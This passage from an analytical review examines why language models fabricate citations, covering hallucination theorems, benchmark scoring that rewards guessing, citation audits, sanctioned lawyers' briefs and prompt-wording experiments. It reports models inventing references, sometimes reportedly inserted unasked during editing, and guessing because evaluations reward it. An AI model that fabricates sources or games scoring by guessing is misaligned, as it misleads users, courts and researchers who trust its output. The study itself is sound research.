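A later theorem can cover references that a model has seen often but learned badly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect generating text with a simpler task, which is deciding whether a given text is valid. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid texts and half are plausible errors. Any language model can take this test if one counts a text as accepted whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that, for a model fresh from pretraining:

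share of generated texts with errors ≥ 2 × (share of test items misjudged) − (valid texts ÷ possible errors) − miscalibration

The factor of 2 compensates for the half-and-half mix. When false texts greatly outnumber valid ones and the model is well calibrated, the last two terms are small. A model that misjudges 10% of the items must then generate errors at least about 20% of the time.

The reason for the misjudgements does not matter. The facts may have been missing from the model's training data, or it may be what Kalai and colleagues call a poor model, one that cannot represent a pattern or has not learned it well. Their main example is a model that miscounts the letters in a word, but the description also fits a model that was trained on a reference fifty times and still cannot distinguish it from a plausible imitation.

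Xu and colleagues ran a similar test. They showed each of thirteen models 50 valid and 50 invalid references and asked whether each was real. The models were right only 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing, and they rejected 70% of the valid references. That result doesn't belong in the formula, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to texts, not its answers to a question. The formula also assumes errors drawn at random, whereas Xu and colleagues took their invalid references from published papers, where some had already misled human authors. The result still suggests that models have trouble telling real references from false ones, even when nobody asks them to produce any.

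The theorem also applies to prompted models, but it averages errors over a range of prompts and does not separate the effect of one prompt from another. Kalai and colleagues also list prompts unlike the training data as a source of error. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true continuation. A request for twenty papers on a subject with only five is similar. The theory behind the model view is therefore consistent with prompts causing fabrication.

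### Why models guess instead of giving no reference

These theorems describe models that have only been pretrained. People mostly use models that have also gone through post-training, which can teach them to answer "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for models without post-training. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

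They say models keep guessing because of how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

For example, suppose a test asks for 100 references and gives one point for each real one, and the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being a real paper. A model that always guesses would average 10 points and 90 fabricated citations. It would rank above a model that always says "I don't know", which would fabricate nothing and score zero. If each wrong answer lost a point, the guessing model would average −80 and rank lower.

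Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer that contained hallucinations. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so they can unintentionally favour models that guess.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered almost all of them and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. But o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, so it would rank above the more reliable GPT-5-mini on a leaderboard based on accuracy.

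Most of these benchmarks consist of factual questions, mathematical problems or programming tasks, so the argument applies to citations only if a tendency to guess on such tests carries over to lists of references. Naser's audit contains a hint that it does. Every model was required to give at least eight references in each of 606 free-recall answers, or at least 4,848 in all. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano gave only 3,555 and 3,293 citations in total, even though those totals probably include references copied from supplied lists. The other eight models gave between 5,393 and 9,117. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano also had the lowest fabrication rates at the strict threshold. However, copied references may make up more of their totals, which alone would lower their rates, so the comparison cannot show how much giving fewer citations helped.

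The tendency to guess also depends on instructions. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rules in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When they did this, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini. Post-training may dispose a model to guess or to abstain, but the prompt still affects how often it does so.

In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues call hallucination an unintended outcome of training and evaluation "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". This is compatible with the model view, which does not require every language model to fabricate. The article does not settle what happens when nobody asks for a reference. The scoring argument explains why a model would guess when asked a question, but if the prompt does not ask for a reference, a citation would not answer any question in it, and an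 ordinary accuracy test gives no extra point for adding one.

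## Whether models give references nobody asked for

The view that models fabricate citations only when asked to cite depends on Naser's count of 0 citations in 3,030 answers. That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompts included an instruction not to cite, and the program that searched the answers would have missed many ordinary references.

### Forbidding citations is different from not asking for them

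Naser writes in the main text that these prompts "did not request citations or references", but the wording in the appendix shows that they explicitly prohibited them. The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question, told each model "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references" and asked it to explain the ideas in its own words. The user prompt then asked for an explanation of the topic and repeated the instruction not to provide citations or list specific papers.

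These prompts prohibit references, so they measure whether a model obeys. A model that never cites unless asked would score zero on this test, but so would one that adds references to, say, 40% of its explanations when the prompt doesn't mention them, as long as both follow instructions. The request view would be right only about the first model, and the test could not show which model was which.

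The prompts with the ban also set a different task from the prompts that asked for citations. They asked for explanations of ideas rather than lists of papers, and an explanation, unlike a list of papers, can do without references.

People who want an explanation without false references can tell the model not to cite. All ten models complied every time, as far as the program could detect. But this doesn't show that models leave out references when the prompt doesn't mention them.

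### What the program counted as a citation

Naser used a stricter search program for these 3,030 answers than for the rest of the audit. The program counted text as a citation only if it had at least two of three features: an author and year in a recognisable format, the name of a journal or conference, and either a DOI or volume and page numbers.

Two of the audit's topics were transformers (the design behind most current language models) and AlphaFold (a program that predicts the shapes of proteins). The examples below apply the rule to some natural ways of mentioning the main papers on these topics.

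| Text in an answer | Features present | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Vaswani et al. (2017) | Author and year | No |
| the paper "Attention Is All You Need" | None | No |
| the 2021 AlphaFold paper in *Nature* | Journal | No |
| Vaswani et al. (2017), *Advances in Neural Information Processing Systems* | Author and year, journal | Yes |

A reader could find the right paper from any of the four forms. The program would miss the first three, which are the ones we would expect in a prose explanation, where volume and page numbers are rare. It would also miss an invented reference in the same style, such as "Chen et al. (2019)".

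When prompts asked for citations, the program searched the answers for author-year patterns in parentheses, numbered reference lists, and DOIs or web addresses. The same short reference could therefore count as a citation in one condition and not in the other. Naser chose the stricter rule to avoid false positives, such as mistaking "Northridge (1994)", an earthquake, for a citation. That is sensible when false positives would inflate a total. But when the result is zero, missed citations are the more serious error, and Naser reports no test of how many the stricter rule misses.

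In places, Naser says more carefully that no model produced "formal" citations. The data can support that description of what happened under the ban, but not the conclusion that all the fabrication comes from the request for citations, because an informal reference can also be to a work that doesn't exist.

### How much a zero can rule out

Even with a perfect detector, finding no citations would not prove that the citing rate is zero. If a model cites in a share *p* of its answers, and the answers are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no citation in *n* answers is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

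(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| What counts as one independent observation | *n* | 95% upper bound on the citing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each answer, all ten models pooled | 3,030 | 0.1% |
| Each answer from one model | 303 | 1% |
| Each topic, for one model | 101 | 3% |

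The pooled bound applies to the average of the ten models, so we can learn little from it about any particular model. It would still hold if one model cited in 1% of its answers and the other nine never did. For a single model, the bound is about 1%.

Even that bound may be too low, because each model gave three answers on each of 101 topics, and answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. A model that names a famous paper in one explanation of transformers will probably name it in the other two. If the three answers were always alike, there would in effect be only 101 observations per model, not 303. The bound for one model therefore lies between 1% and 3%, depending on how similar the three answers to each prompt are.

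Missed citations raise the bound further. The program's true detection rate is unknown, but if it recognised only one in five of the answers that contained a citation, each bound would be five times as high, and the range for one model would run from about 5% to 15%.

These figures are still fairly low, but they apply only to prompts that forbid citations, on the audit's own topics. A larger sample under the same ban would make them more precise, but still wouldn't show what models do when the prompt doesn't mention citations.

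### Editing tools that add references

Several people say that an AI tool added false references while it was editing their text. If they are right, models sometimes fabricate citations without being asked for any. An account is stronger evidence if the person saved the prompt than if they only described it later, because others can check that the prompt didn't ask for references.

Maxim Topaz, an associate professor at the Columbia School of Nursing, studies false references in medical papers. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, he describes how an AI app inserted a fake citation into one of his own papers while he was using it to polish the text. He was mortified, so he had little reason to invent the story. But the article doesn't include the app's name or his instructions to it. Topaz also explains there that such mishaps arise when an author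 states a fact and asks AI for a citation, so he may have asked for one himself. The article therefore contains, at most, his claim that he didn't.

Lawyers have given similar accounts, usually while facing punishment. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing briefs full of invented legal authority. Of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief, 21 were false. He told the court that he had written the drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT, and run the results through other AI programs to check for errors. He did not read the enhanced versions before filing. In the Daily Journal's *State Court of Appeal issues 1st opinion sanctioning lawyer for AI 'hallucinations'* (2025), he recalls asking ChatGPT to "enhance the writing, the wording" and make it look more professional. According to LAist, he also said he had not known that it would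 add case citations.

In his written response to the court, however, he acknowledged relying on AI "to support citation of legal issues", which sounds more like a request for authorities. The court did not need to decide whether he had asked for them, because lawyers must check their citations wherever they come from. Most of the false material was invented quotations from real cases, and only the few cases that did not exist are fabricated citations.

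A Texas lawyer's account fits the claim more closely. According to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing*, he said he had pasted a draft into ChatGPT's legal tool to improve the writing. He said the tool changed some citations he had taken from Westlaw, a legal database, and added references that had not been in the draft. He had at first blamed a Westlaw research tool.

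A model that rewrites a lawyer's brief may miscopy citations already in the draft or add new ones. Miscopying can turn a real reference into a false one, but the model had to reproduce that citation because it was in the draft. An added reference is better evidence that models cite without being asked. If the lawyer kept both the draft and the edited version, comparing them would show which error occurred.

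In *Kosel Equity v. MacGregor*, the Connecticut Supreme Court asked the lawyers whether they had used AI. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Kosel Equity, LLC v. MacGregor*, they said they had done their research in Lexis, a legal database, and had used ChatGPT only after drafting, to help with organisation, formatting and the word limit. Read's *Attys Regret Unnoticed ChatGPT Errors In Conn. Court Filings* (2026) adds that they had asked it to help limit duplicate passages. In a memo quoted in Government Technology's *Connecticut Supreme Court Asked to Dismiss Case Due to AI*, the lawyers wrote that they had not noticed that AI "had intuitively made changes to the brief".

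The court ordered one of the lawyers to complete further education. MLex's *Conn. Justices Order Education For Atty Who Missed AI Flubs* reports that the court attributed seven errors to ChatGPT and to negligence in using it. This gives the lawyers' account some official support, but it does not establish exactly what they typed. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT added any non-existent cases. Government Technology's example is a quoted phrase that does not appear in the cited case.

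Other courts have had good reason to doubt such explanations. *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), a US federal appeals court opinion, lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a single brief. The lawyer first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. When the court asked specifically about AI, she said she had used it to organise her arguments and break up long paragraphs. The court did not believe she had used it only for that, and concluded that AI had drafted a substantial part, if not all, of the brief.

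A brief in *Smith v. Athena Construction Group* (2025), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, cited nine cases, all of them wrongly in some respect, and one of the nine did not exist. Law360's *Atty Sanctioned For 'Reckless' AI Use In DC FCA Case* reports that the lawyer at first suspected that two AI-powered writing aids, Grammarly and ProWritingAid, had inserted the errors, although nobody had asked them for citations. He later told the court that he had asked an AI research tool to find authorities for various legal propositions.

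Lawyers in this position have a motive to describe their use of AI as editing, because saying that a tool spoiled finished work sounds less careless than admitting they asked it for cases and filed the results unread. Several such accounts are therefore weaker evidence than they would be from people with nothing to lose. Together with Topaz's, they make it plausible that editing tools sometimes add references, but no saved conversation backs any of them. We also cannot tell from them how often this happens, because people whose tools edit their text without trouble have no reason to report it.

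### Text that calls for a reference

One case has a better record of what the person typed. Dechert (2024) describes an expert declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor, in a lawsuit over a Minnesota law on deepfakes. Hancock had asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft paragraphs from his bullet points, in which he had written "[cite]" to remind himself to add references later. Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* reproduces a statement in which he explains that the model inserted references and deleted the placeholders, so he forgot to go back. Two of the studies did not exist.

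Hancock did not mean to ask for citations, but his prompt contained "[cite]", which marks a place where a reference belongs. The model had only the prompt's text, so the case is better evidence that users can request citations by accident than that models add them unasked.

Drafts can need references in less obvious ways. A sentence may begin "Several studies have found" and name none, or a paragraph may make one unsupported claim among five that have sources. Some kinds of document need references throughout. The California Court of Appeal notes that the state's court rules require lawyers to support each point in a brief with authority where possible. A model that has learned from many such briefs may well add citations when someone asks it to make one look more professional.

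Defenders of the request view could reply that all of these are requests in a broad sense, but if any text that normally has references counts as a request, then so does almost every academic or legal document, and the claim that models never fabricate citations without a request becomes close to true by definition. The advice to avoid asking would also do little to help people who, like Hancock, do not realise that they have asked. Naser avoids this problem by referring to "the explicit request to cite". One well-documented case of a model adding a false reference during editing would refute that narrower view as a general claim.

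The same ambiguity affects the fabricated citations that Naboulsi found in answers to prompts with no added request for citations, because many of the questions already required naming existing works. For example, "Which decisions limited this rule?" can't be answered completely without naming decisions. The absence of an added request therefore doesn't establish that nothing in the prompts called for references.

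Legal drafting would be a good place to look for unrequested citations. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes an experiment in which researchers gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. The drafts contained over 8,000 citations, an average of about ten per draft if each model answered each prompt once. The researchers checked the citations against Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, and found that 6.57% of GPT-5.1's were hallucinated. Ten citations per draft would be striking if the prompts asked only for a draft, but the number alone does not show whether they also asked for authorities, so the experiment does not establish that models cite in legal drafts without a request.

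### Models with almost no prompt

A reference that a model writes without a prompt cannot be the result of a request. Base models, which have had no post-training, can generate text from an empty prompt, so researchers can use them to test whether models write references without being asked. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compares text that the small SmolLM and SmolLM2 base models generated from an empty prompt with text they generated to continue a passage from an existing document. The text generated from an empty prompt was more similar to the training data. This would be expected if an unprompted model samples from the whole range of text it has learned, while a passage narrows the range of topics.

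Such a model should therefore write references about as often as its training documents contain them. If one document in fifty had a reference list, roughly one in fifty texts generated without a prompt should have one. The generated text became less similar to the training data as it grew longer, so the models were not simply copying whole documents, and some of those references would probably be false.

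This is a prediction, because the study measured similarity, not the number of references. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) provides slightly more direct evidence. Kwon and Zou gave models minimal inputs with no topic and found that each model family tended to write about different subjects. OpenAI's GPT-OSS wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time. Meta's Llama most often produced literary text, and Alibaba's Qwen often produced multiple-choice questions. Any citing rate under these conditions would therefore vary by family, since programming exercises rarely contain references.

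Some of Llama's output broke down into repetition and included web addresses of personal Facebook and Instagram accounts. Nobody had asked for links, so a model can point to outside sources without being asked. But a link to a social media account is not a citation of a work, and these links may have led to real pages.

We can be certain that nobody asked the models for citations in these experiments, but the experiments don't measure how often models cite. Naboulsi's results partly address this. The base models that stopped citing when asked for citations must have been citing, sometimes falsely, when given only the question.

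People seldom use base models this way, so the result matters little for everyday use, but it matters more for the argument about causes. If base models write references without being asked and assistants rarely do, then post-training has suppressed the behavior. Whether an assistant's answer includes citations would then depend on its training as well as on whether the user asked for them.

### Why published papers cannot show what authors asked

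The largest sources of evidence on false references are audits of published papers. Topaz's audit in *The Lancet* searched millions of biomedical papers and found more than 4,000 citations to non-existent research in nearly 3,000 of them. The number had grown twelvefold in three years, according to CBS News. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes another audit of 2.2 million citations in 56,000 papers. That audit found invalid citations in 1.07% of the papers and an increase of 80.9% in 2025.

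These audits show that false references reach print, but not how they got into the manuscripts. One author may have asked a chatbot for a source, another may have used an editing tool that added the same false reference, and a third may have copied it from an earlier paper. The printed entries would be identical, so no checking program could tell them apart. The rise in false references over time suggests that AI is responsible for many of them, but it doesn't show whether they came from requests for sources or from editing, since people could have been using AI more for both.

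Lists of court cases have a similar limitation. Elrod cites a database by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, that listed 239 cases of hallucinated material from US lawyers by February 2026. Unlike published papers, court records sometimes include the lawyer's explanation, but it may be unreliable.

Authors also remove the false references they notice, and they may notice the ones they requested more often than the ones they didn't. Someone who asks for a source is likely to look at the answer, but someone whose editing tool adds a reference may not know to check for one. If models gave authors 1,000 false references on request and another 50 without a request, and authors caught 90% of the requested references but only 20% of the others, 100 requested and 40 unrequested references would reach print. The unrequested ones would make up about 5% of the false references that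 the models wrote and 29% of those that readers see.

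## How the wording of a request changes the rate

Researchers running an experiment know what the prompt asked for, which they usually can't tell from a published paper. They can keep the model fixed, reword the request and see whether the fabrication rate changes. If fabrication comes from what a model has learned, rewording should matter mainly when it changes which works the request covers, since a model knows some works better than others. If the request itself causes fabrication, other changes in wording could matter just as much.

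### Recent papers and influential ones

Naser's "recent" prompt produced a higher fabrication rate than the "seminal" prompt in all ten models. The gap ran from 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. The exact levels are doubtful because the reported rates, 74.1% for "recent" and 55.0% for "seminal", do not fit the audit's pooled rate.

The prompts in Naser's appendix differ in several ways, although Naser describes them as having the same syntax. The "seminal" prompt was a command to list "the most important and influential papers" on a topic, and it named no period. The "recent" prompt was a question about the most significant advances of 2020–2025, followed by a request for the key papers. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

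The requested publication period is the most likely cause. A model asked for influential papers can cite the ones it recalls best from any decade, but a request for papers from 2020 to 2025 limits it to six years, the last of which its training data may not cover. Naser similarly explains that many documents discuss a seminal work, while a recent one may appear in very few or postdate the training data.

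### A strict range of years

Zhao, Tang and Qian tested the effect of specifying a publication period more directly. They took 144 questions, such as what evidence supports a given claim, from six groups of subjects ranging from software engineering to the humanities. Four models answered each question without access to outside sources, writing a short academic text and a list of references. The baseline prompt asked for one paragraph with exactly five citations. The second prompt added a strict range of publication years. The third told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, as the makers of a commercial writing assistant might. The fourth asked for a survey-style overview with eight citations, and the fifth combined all three changes.

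The models gave 17,443 citations in 2,880 answers. The table shows the share of citations that the checking program confirmed were real. It omits results for the survey-style prompt used alone.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| No claims of access to training documents | 34.9% | 17.5% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
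| Strict range of years | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| All three changes combined | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

When the request specified a range of years, the share of citations that existed fell to less than a third of its level without the range for Claude Sonnet, and to less than a sixth for the other three models. At most 2.6% of any model's citations fell outside the range, so a developer who checked only the dates would have found almost nothing wrong.

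The combined prompt gave the lowest shares, but the range accounted for about 95% of the drop for both Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o.

All 144 date ranges ended in 2025, and their median length was five years, so the prompt was also a request for recent papers, some of which the models could not have known. Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024, so that model cannot have learned of any paper published in 2025. Zhao, Tang and Qian did not test older ranges, such as 1995 to 2000, which would be needed to separate the effect of having a range from the effect of recency. If recency is the problem, an older range should do much less harm.

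The instruction about training documents changed little. The drops for Claude Sonnet and Qwen could be due to chance, and the confidence intervals for GPT-4o's 6.0-point drop and Llama's 2.3-point drop barely exclude zero. Part of the drop may come from how the citations were checked. The models left out DOIs more often under this instruction, and without a DOI to find the matching record, the program may fail to confirm a real paper.

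### What the unresolved citations contain

Depending on the model and prompt, the program left between 36% and 61% of citations "unresolved", neither accepted nor rejected, so the fabrication rate cannot be calculated from the share of existing citations alone. For Claude Sonnet at baseline, the program labelled 38.1% of citations existing, 15.7% fabricated and 46.2% unresolved.

Zhao, Tang and Qian checked 100 citations by hand to see what the labels were worth.

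| Program's label | Existed | Still unresolved | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing (32) | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Unresolved (35) | 4 | 15 | 16 |
| Fabricated (33) | 2 | 2 | 29 |

The program and the human checkers agreed on 75 of the 100 citations. Given how often each used the three labels, they would have agreed on about 33 by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (75 − 33) ÷ (100 − 33), or 0.63. Most disagreements were over unresolved citations.

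These results allow a better estimate of the fabrication rate. Suppose that 16 in every 35 unresolved citations are fabricated under every prompt. For Claude Sonnet, the rates are then:

baseline: 15.7% + 46.2% × (16 ÷ 35) ≈ 37%

range of years: 34.7% + 53.3% × (16 ÷ 35) ≈ 59%

By the same calculation, GPT-4o's rate rises from about 50% to about 69%. The increases of 22 and 19 points are similar to the gap between Naser's two prompts, although the checkers and models differ.

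The share of unresolved citations that are fabricated may also depend on the prompt. When asked for papers from certain years, a model can cite one from that period or put a false date on an older one. Suppose it cites a real 2012 paper, dates it 2022 and gets everything else right. The program gives 0.60 for the title, 0.20 for the authors and 0.05 for the venue, which adds up to exactly the 0.85 needed for "existing". If the model also omits an author, the citation becomes unresolved. Some of the fall in existing citations may therefore come from real papers with false dates.

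False dates cannot explain the whole result. A real title alone scores 0.60, enough to avoid the "fabricated" label, yet the share of citations with that label rose from 15.7% to 34.7% for Claude Sonnet and from 28.1% to 45.1% for GPT-4o.

### Changing the works or changing the manner of asking

Some changes to a prompt change which papers are correct answers, such as asking for papers from the past five years instead of the most influential papers. Others, such as adding an instruction not to claim access to training documents, leave the correct answers the same. This distinction is central to the dispute. If fabrication depends on what the model knows, we would expect asking for different works to have a large effect on the rate. A large effect from changing only the manner of asking would show that the prompt matters even when the model's knowledge of the requested works stays the same.

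Zhao, Tang and Qian's results fit the first pattern. For Claude Sonnet, the range of years lowered the share of citations that exist about eight times as much as the instruction about training documents did, and for GPT-4o almost four times as much. But this instruction is a weak test of the manner of asking, because there is no obvious reason for it to affect references. The researchers also used only one wording for each prompt and question, and left paraphrases to future work, so their experiment doesn't show whether "list", "recommend" and "could you suggest" give different fabrication rates.

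Asking for a specialised review instead of a general one does not always change the fabrication rate much. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o fabricated 16.7% of citations in general reviews and 24% in specialised ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

A rewording meant to change only how a question is asked can also change which works the model cites. *Enhancing AI Chatbot Responses in Health Care* compares plain questions to ChatGPT with versions rewritten in a structured format called SMART. Fabricated references appeared in 17.4% of answers to the plain questions and 11.8% of answers to the structured ones. But the plain questions drew more references to institutional websites and clinical guidelines, while the structured ones drew more to scientific articles. The researchers did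 not test the difference in fabrication rates for significance because the two sets of references were so unlike.

### Is "recent" a framing or a request for unfamiliar works?

Naser calls the difference between the two free-recall prompts a "framing effect", which suggests that the word "recent" changes the model's behavior regardless of how well its training data covers the works. The other explanation is that the word directs the model to works that its training data barely covers.

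*GhostCite* seems to support the second explanation. Xu and colleagues set no range of years, so the models chose the dates. The program rejected 27.61% of the references dated 2000, and the share rose steadily to 98.75% of those dated 2025.

A fabricated paper's only publication year is the one the model gave it, so the rise could have two causes. Models may fail more often when they try to recall recent papers, or they may give recent dates to papers they have invented for other reasons. Suppose a model cites 100 real papers, half from before 2015 and half from later, and invents another 100, dating 90 of them after 2015. Then 10 of its 60 early references are fabricated, or 17%, compared with 90 of its 140 later ones, or 64%. The fabrication rate rises with the date even though the model recalled old and new papers equally well.

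Models probably also recall recent papers less reliably. The number of genuine references in *GhostCite* rose from 2015 to 2020 and then declined, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the end of the models' training data. Very few genuine references to 2025 papers were possible. The experiment by Zhao, Tang and Qian also supports this explanation, because the prompt specified the publication period. Requiring recent papers made genuine references much rarer, which would not have happened if models only tended to give invented references recent dates.

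A reference's publication year is a weak guide to whether it is false. In Naser's data, confirmed citations averaged 11.7 years old and the rest 10.5. Year was the best single clue among 27 features of the text, but it scored only 0.619 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The data probably include references copied from supplied lists, which would weaken the link between year and fabrication. Even so, recency can explain only part of the fabrication, because models also invent many papers with older dates.

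The way citations were checked may exaggerate the gap a little. Zhao, Tang and Qian note that their databases miss some preprints and workshop papers, and recent research is more likely to exist only in those forms. Overall, the evidence suggests that "recent" acts mainly as a request for less familiar works. No experiment has used the word while keeping the requested works the same, so it could also have a separate effect.

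### Permission to say "I don't know"

Telling a model that it may express uncertainty does not change which works are requested, so it tests the effect of wording more directly. One of Naboulsi's four prompts asked the question and also told the model to say plainly if it was not certain that a source existed, because "uncertainty is preferred over a wrong citation".

Of the 900 questions, 300 asked about widely cited works, 300 about real works with only 2 to 49 citations, and 300 about works that do not exist. Naboulsi had confirmed that the works in the last group do not exist by searching the databases for anything similar. The table shows the share of answers with at least one fabricated citation, averaged over the twelve models. Three of the models had no post-training and rarely cited anything, so the rates for the other nine are higher.

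| Work in question | Question alone | Request for two citations | Permission to be uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely cited | 16.2% | 44.9% | 11.4% |
| Little cited | 29.4% | 50.9% | 8.2% |
| Non-existent | 55.0% | 60.8% | 13.9% |

Permission to withhold a reference reduced fabrication by almost three quarters for little-cited and non-existent works, but by less than a third for widely cited ones. The models held back most where they were least likely to know a true reference. By contrast, in the test by Xu and colleagues, models did worse than guessing when they judged whether a reference was real. Models may be better at recognising when they can't recall a reference than at judging one they are shown.

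Asking for two citations had its largest effect on questions about widely cited works. A model that can accurately cite the famous paper must then supply a second one, which it may cite less accurately. A request that seems to change only the format of the answer can therefore change which works the model needs to cite.

Permission reduced fabrication largely by lowering the share of answers that cited anything, from 67.7% to 31.9%. About 33% of all answers contained a fabricated citation without the instruction, and 11% did with it. If the answers that still cited had been as likely to contain a fabrication as before, the 33% would have fallen to about 16%. The further fall to 11% suggests that the remaining citations were also more reliable, probably because more of them were to works the models had learned about.

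The instruction also reduced the share of all answers that gave citations without any fabricated ones, from about 34% to about 21%. The models gave fewer real references as well as fewer fabricated ones, although the fabricated ones fell by a larger proportion.

It is less clear what the models wrote in place of the missing references. Naboulsi describes their abstention rate as near zero. That is hard to reconcile with so many answers without citations, unless the rate counts only explicit admissions of uncertainty. If so, many answers may have kept the claim and left out the reference, as in the documents that Davis and Mahmoud obtained with unconstrained prompts.

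The effect of permission to abstain also varied more between models than the effect of any other change to the prompt. None of the twelve models had more than about 70 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to larger ones. Naboulsi cites an experiment by Ren and colleagues (2026) in which prompts that allowed frontier models to abstain raised the share of science problems they declined to solve from 0% to 27.3%. The experiment did not involve references, but it suggests that stronger models also respond to such permission.

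No prompt in Naboulsi's study combined permission with the explicit request for two citations, so we do not know how much permission helps a student who needs a bibliography. Naser's free-recall prompts came closer. They instructed models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to cite at least eight. Naser did not test the prompts without the confidence instruction, so the audit does not show whether it helped. A useful experiment would ask for "up to eight" papers, with and without permission to return fewer.

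### What the three views make of the evidence

In favor of the request view, these results support Naser's advice to word requests carefully, because the same model can fabricate far more or far less often depending on the prompt. But every prompt in the comparisons by Naser and by Zhao, Tang and Qian asked for references, so the presence of a request cannot explain why some prompts led to more fabrication than others. Naser attributes the difference to the training data, as a defender of the model view would.

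The model view explains the effect of dates well. If it is right, a strict range covering a well-documented older period should do little harm, which researchers could test. The view has more trouble explaining why one added sentence permitting uncertainty removed two thirds of the answers with fabricated citations, since the models had learned the same things and faced the same questions. Defenders can reply, following Kalai and colleagues, that developers' tests reward guessing and that the sentence counteracts a habit the models acquired in training. They can add that the tendency remains even when the prompt suppresses it. On this account, fabrication is a disposition of the model, but the prompt helps determine whether any occurs.

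On the joint view, the effect of a rewording should depend on the model, and it does. Adding the range of years to the prompt lowered Claude Sonnet's share of existing citations from 38.1% to 11.9%, a drop of 26 percentage points, or 69%. GPT-4o's share fell by 22 points, or 92%. Which model is more sensitive to the wording therefore depends on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or as a proportion, and nothing in the data favours either measure. This makes it hard to assign the prompt a fixed share of the blame across models. Within a single model, the drop can still be attributed to the prompt, since only the prompt changed.

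## How subject and number requested change the rate

Two requests with the same wording can still differ in their subject and in the number of references they ask for. A simple recall model shows why both should matter. Suppose a language model can recall K real works on a subject and gives n different references. If n is larger than K, at least n − K of the references must be fabricated:

minimum fabrication rate = 1 − (K ÷ n), or zero if n is no larger than K

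| Real works it can recall (K) | 5 references | 10 references | 20 references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 40% | 70% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

The subject and the training determine K, and the request determines n, so the prompt and the language model both affect the fabrication rate. Their effects depend on each other. Asking for twenty references instead of ten raises the rate by 30 percentage points when K is 6 and by 40 points when K is 12.

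The formula gives only a minimum fabrication rate, because a language model may invent a reference even when it could have recalled a real one. In a stricter version of the recall model, the language model gives every real work it can recall before inventing any. The fabrication rate then equals the minimum, which makes this version easier to test.

### Differences between fields

Using the strict threshold, Naser's audit classed 26.6% of citations as fabricated in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedicine, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering. The field had a larger effect (0.193) than asking for recent rather than seminal papers (0.115). Naser attributes the differences between fields to preprints, blogs and conference papers on AI making up a large part of the training data, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

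The checking program may explain some of the gap. Naser chose one of its three databases, Semantic Scholar, partly for its coverage of computer science and biomedicine, so the program may have missed real engineering papers more often. This is hard to judge because Naser reports the field rates only at the strict threshold.

Xu and colleagues found an even wider range within computer science. Averaged over thirteen models, the fabrication rate was 28.8% in computation and language, 41.9% in machine learning, 57.3% in artificial intelligence and 80.2% in digital libraries. Claude Sonnet 4 fabricated 22% of its references overall but 97.2% of those in digital libraries. In hardware architecture, DeepSeek's model fabricated 8.6% of its references and Grok 4 Fast fabricated 99.2%. The fabrication rate therefore depends on the combination of model and subject.

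The prompt asked for references related to one example paper in each field, so these rates do not measure knowledge of whole fields. In computer vision, graphics and language, the average fabrication rates were between 29% and 34%, and the real papers that models cited most often were famous. In software engineering, programming languages and multimedia, the rates were between 48% and 60%, and the real papers that models cited most often were specialised and probably copied from the prompt. If they were copied, the prompts in those three fields asked about narrower subjects, which may explain part of the difference.

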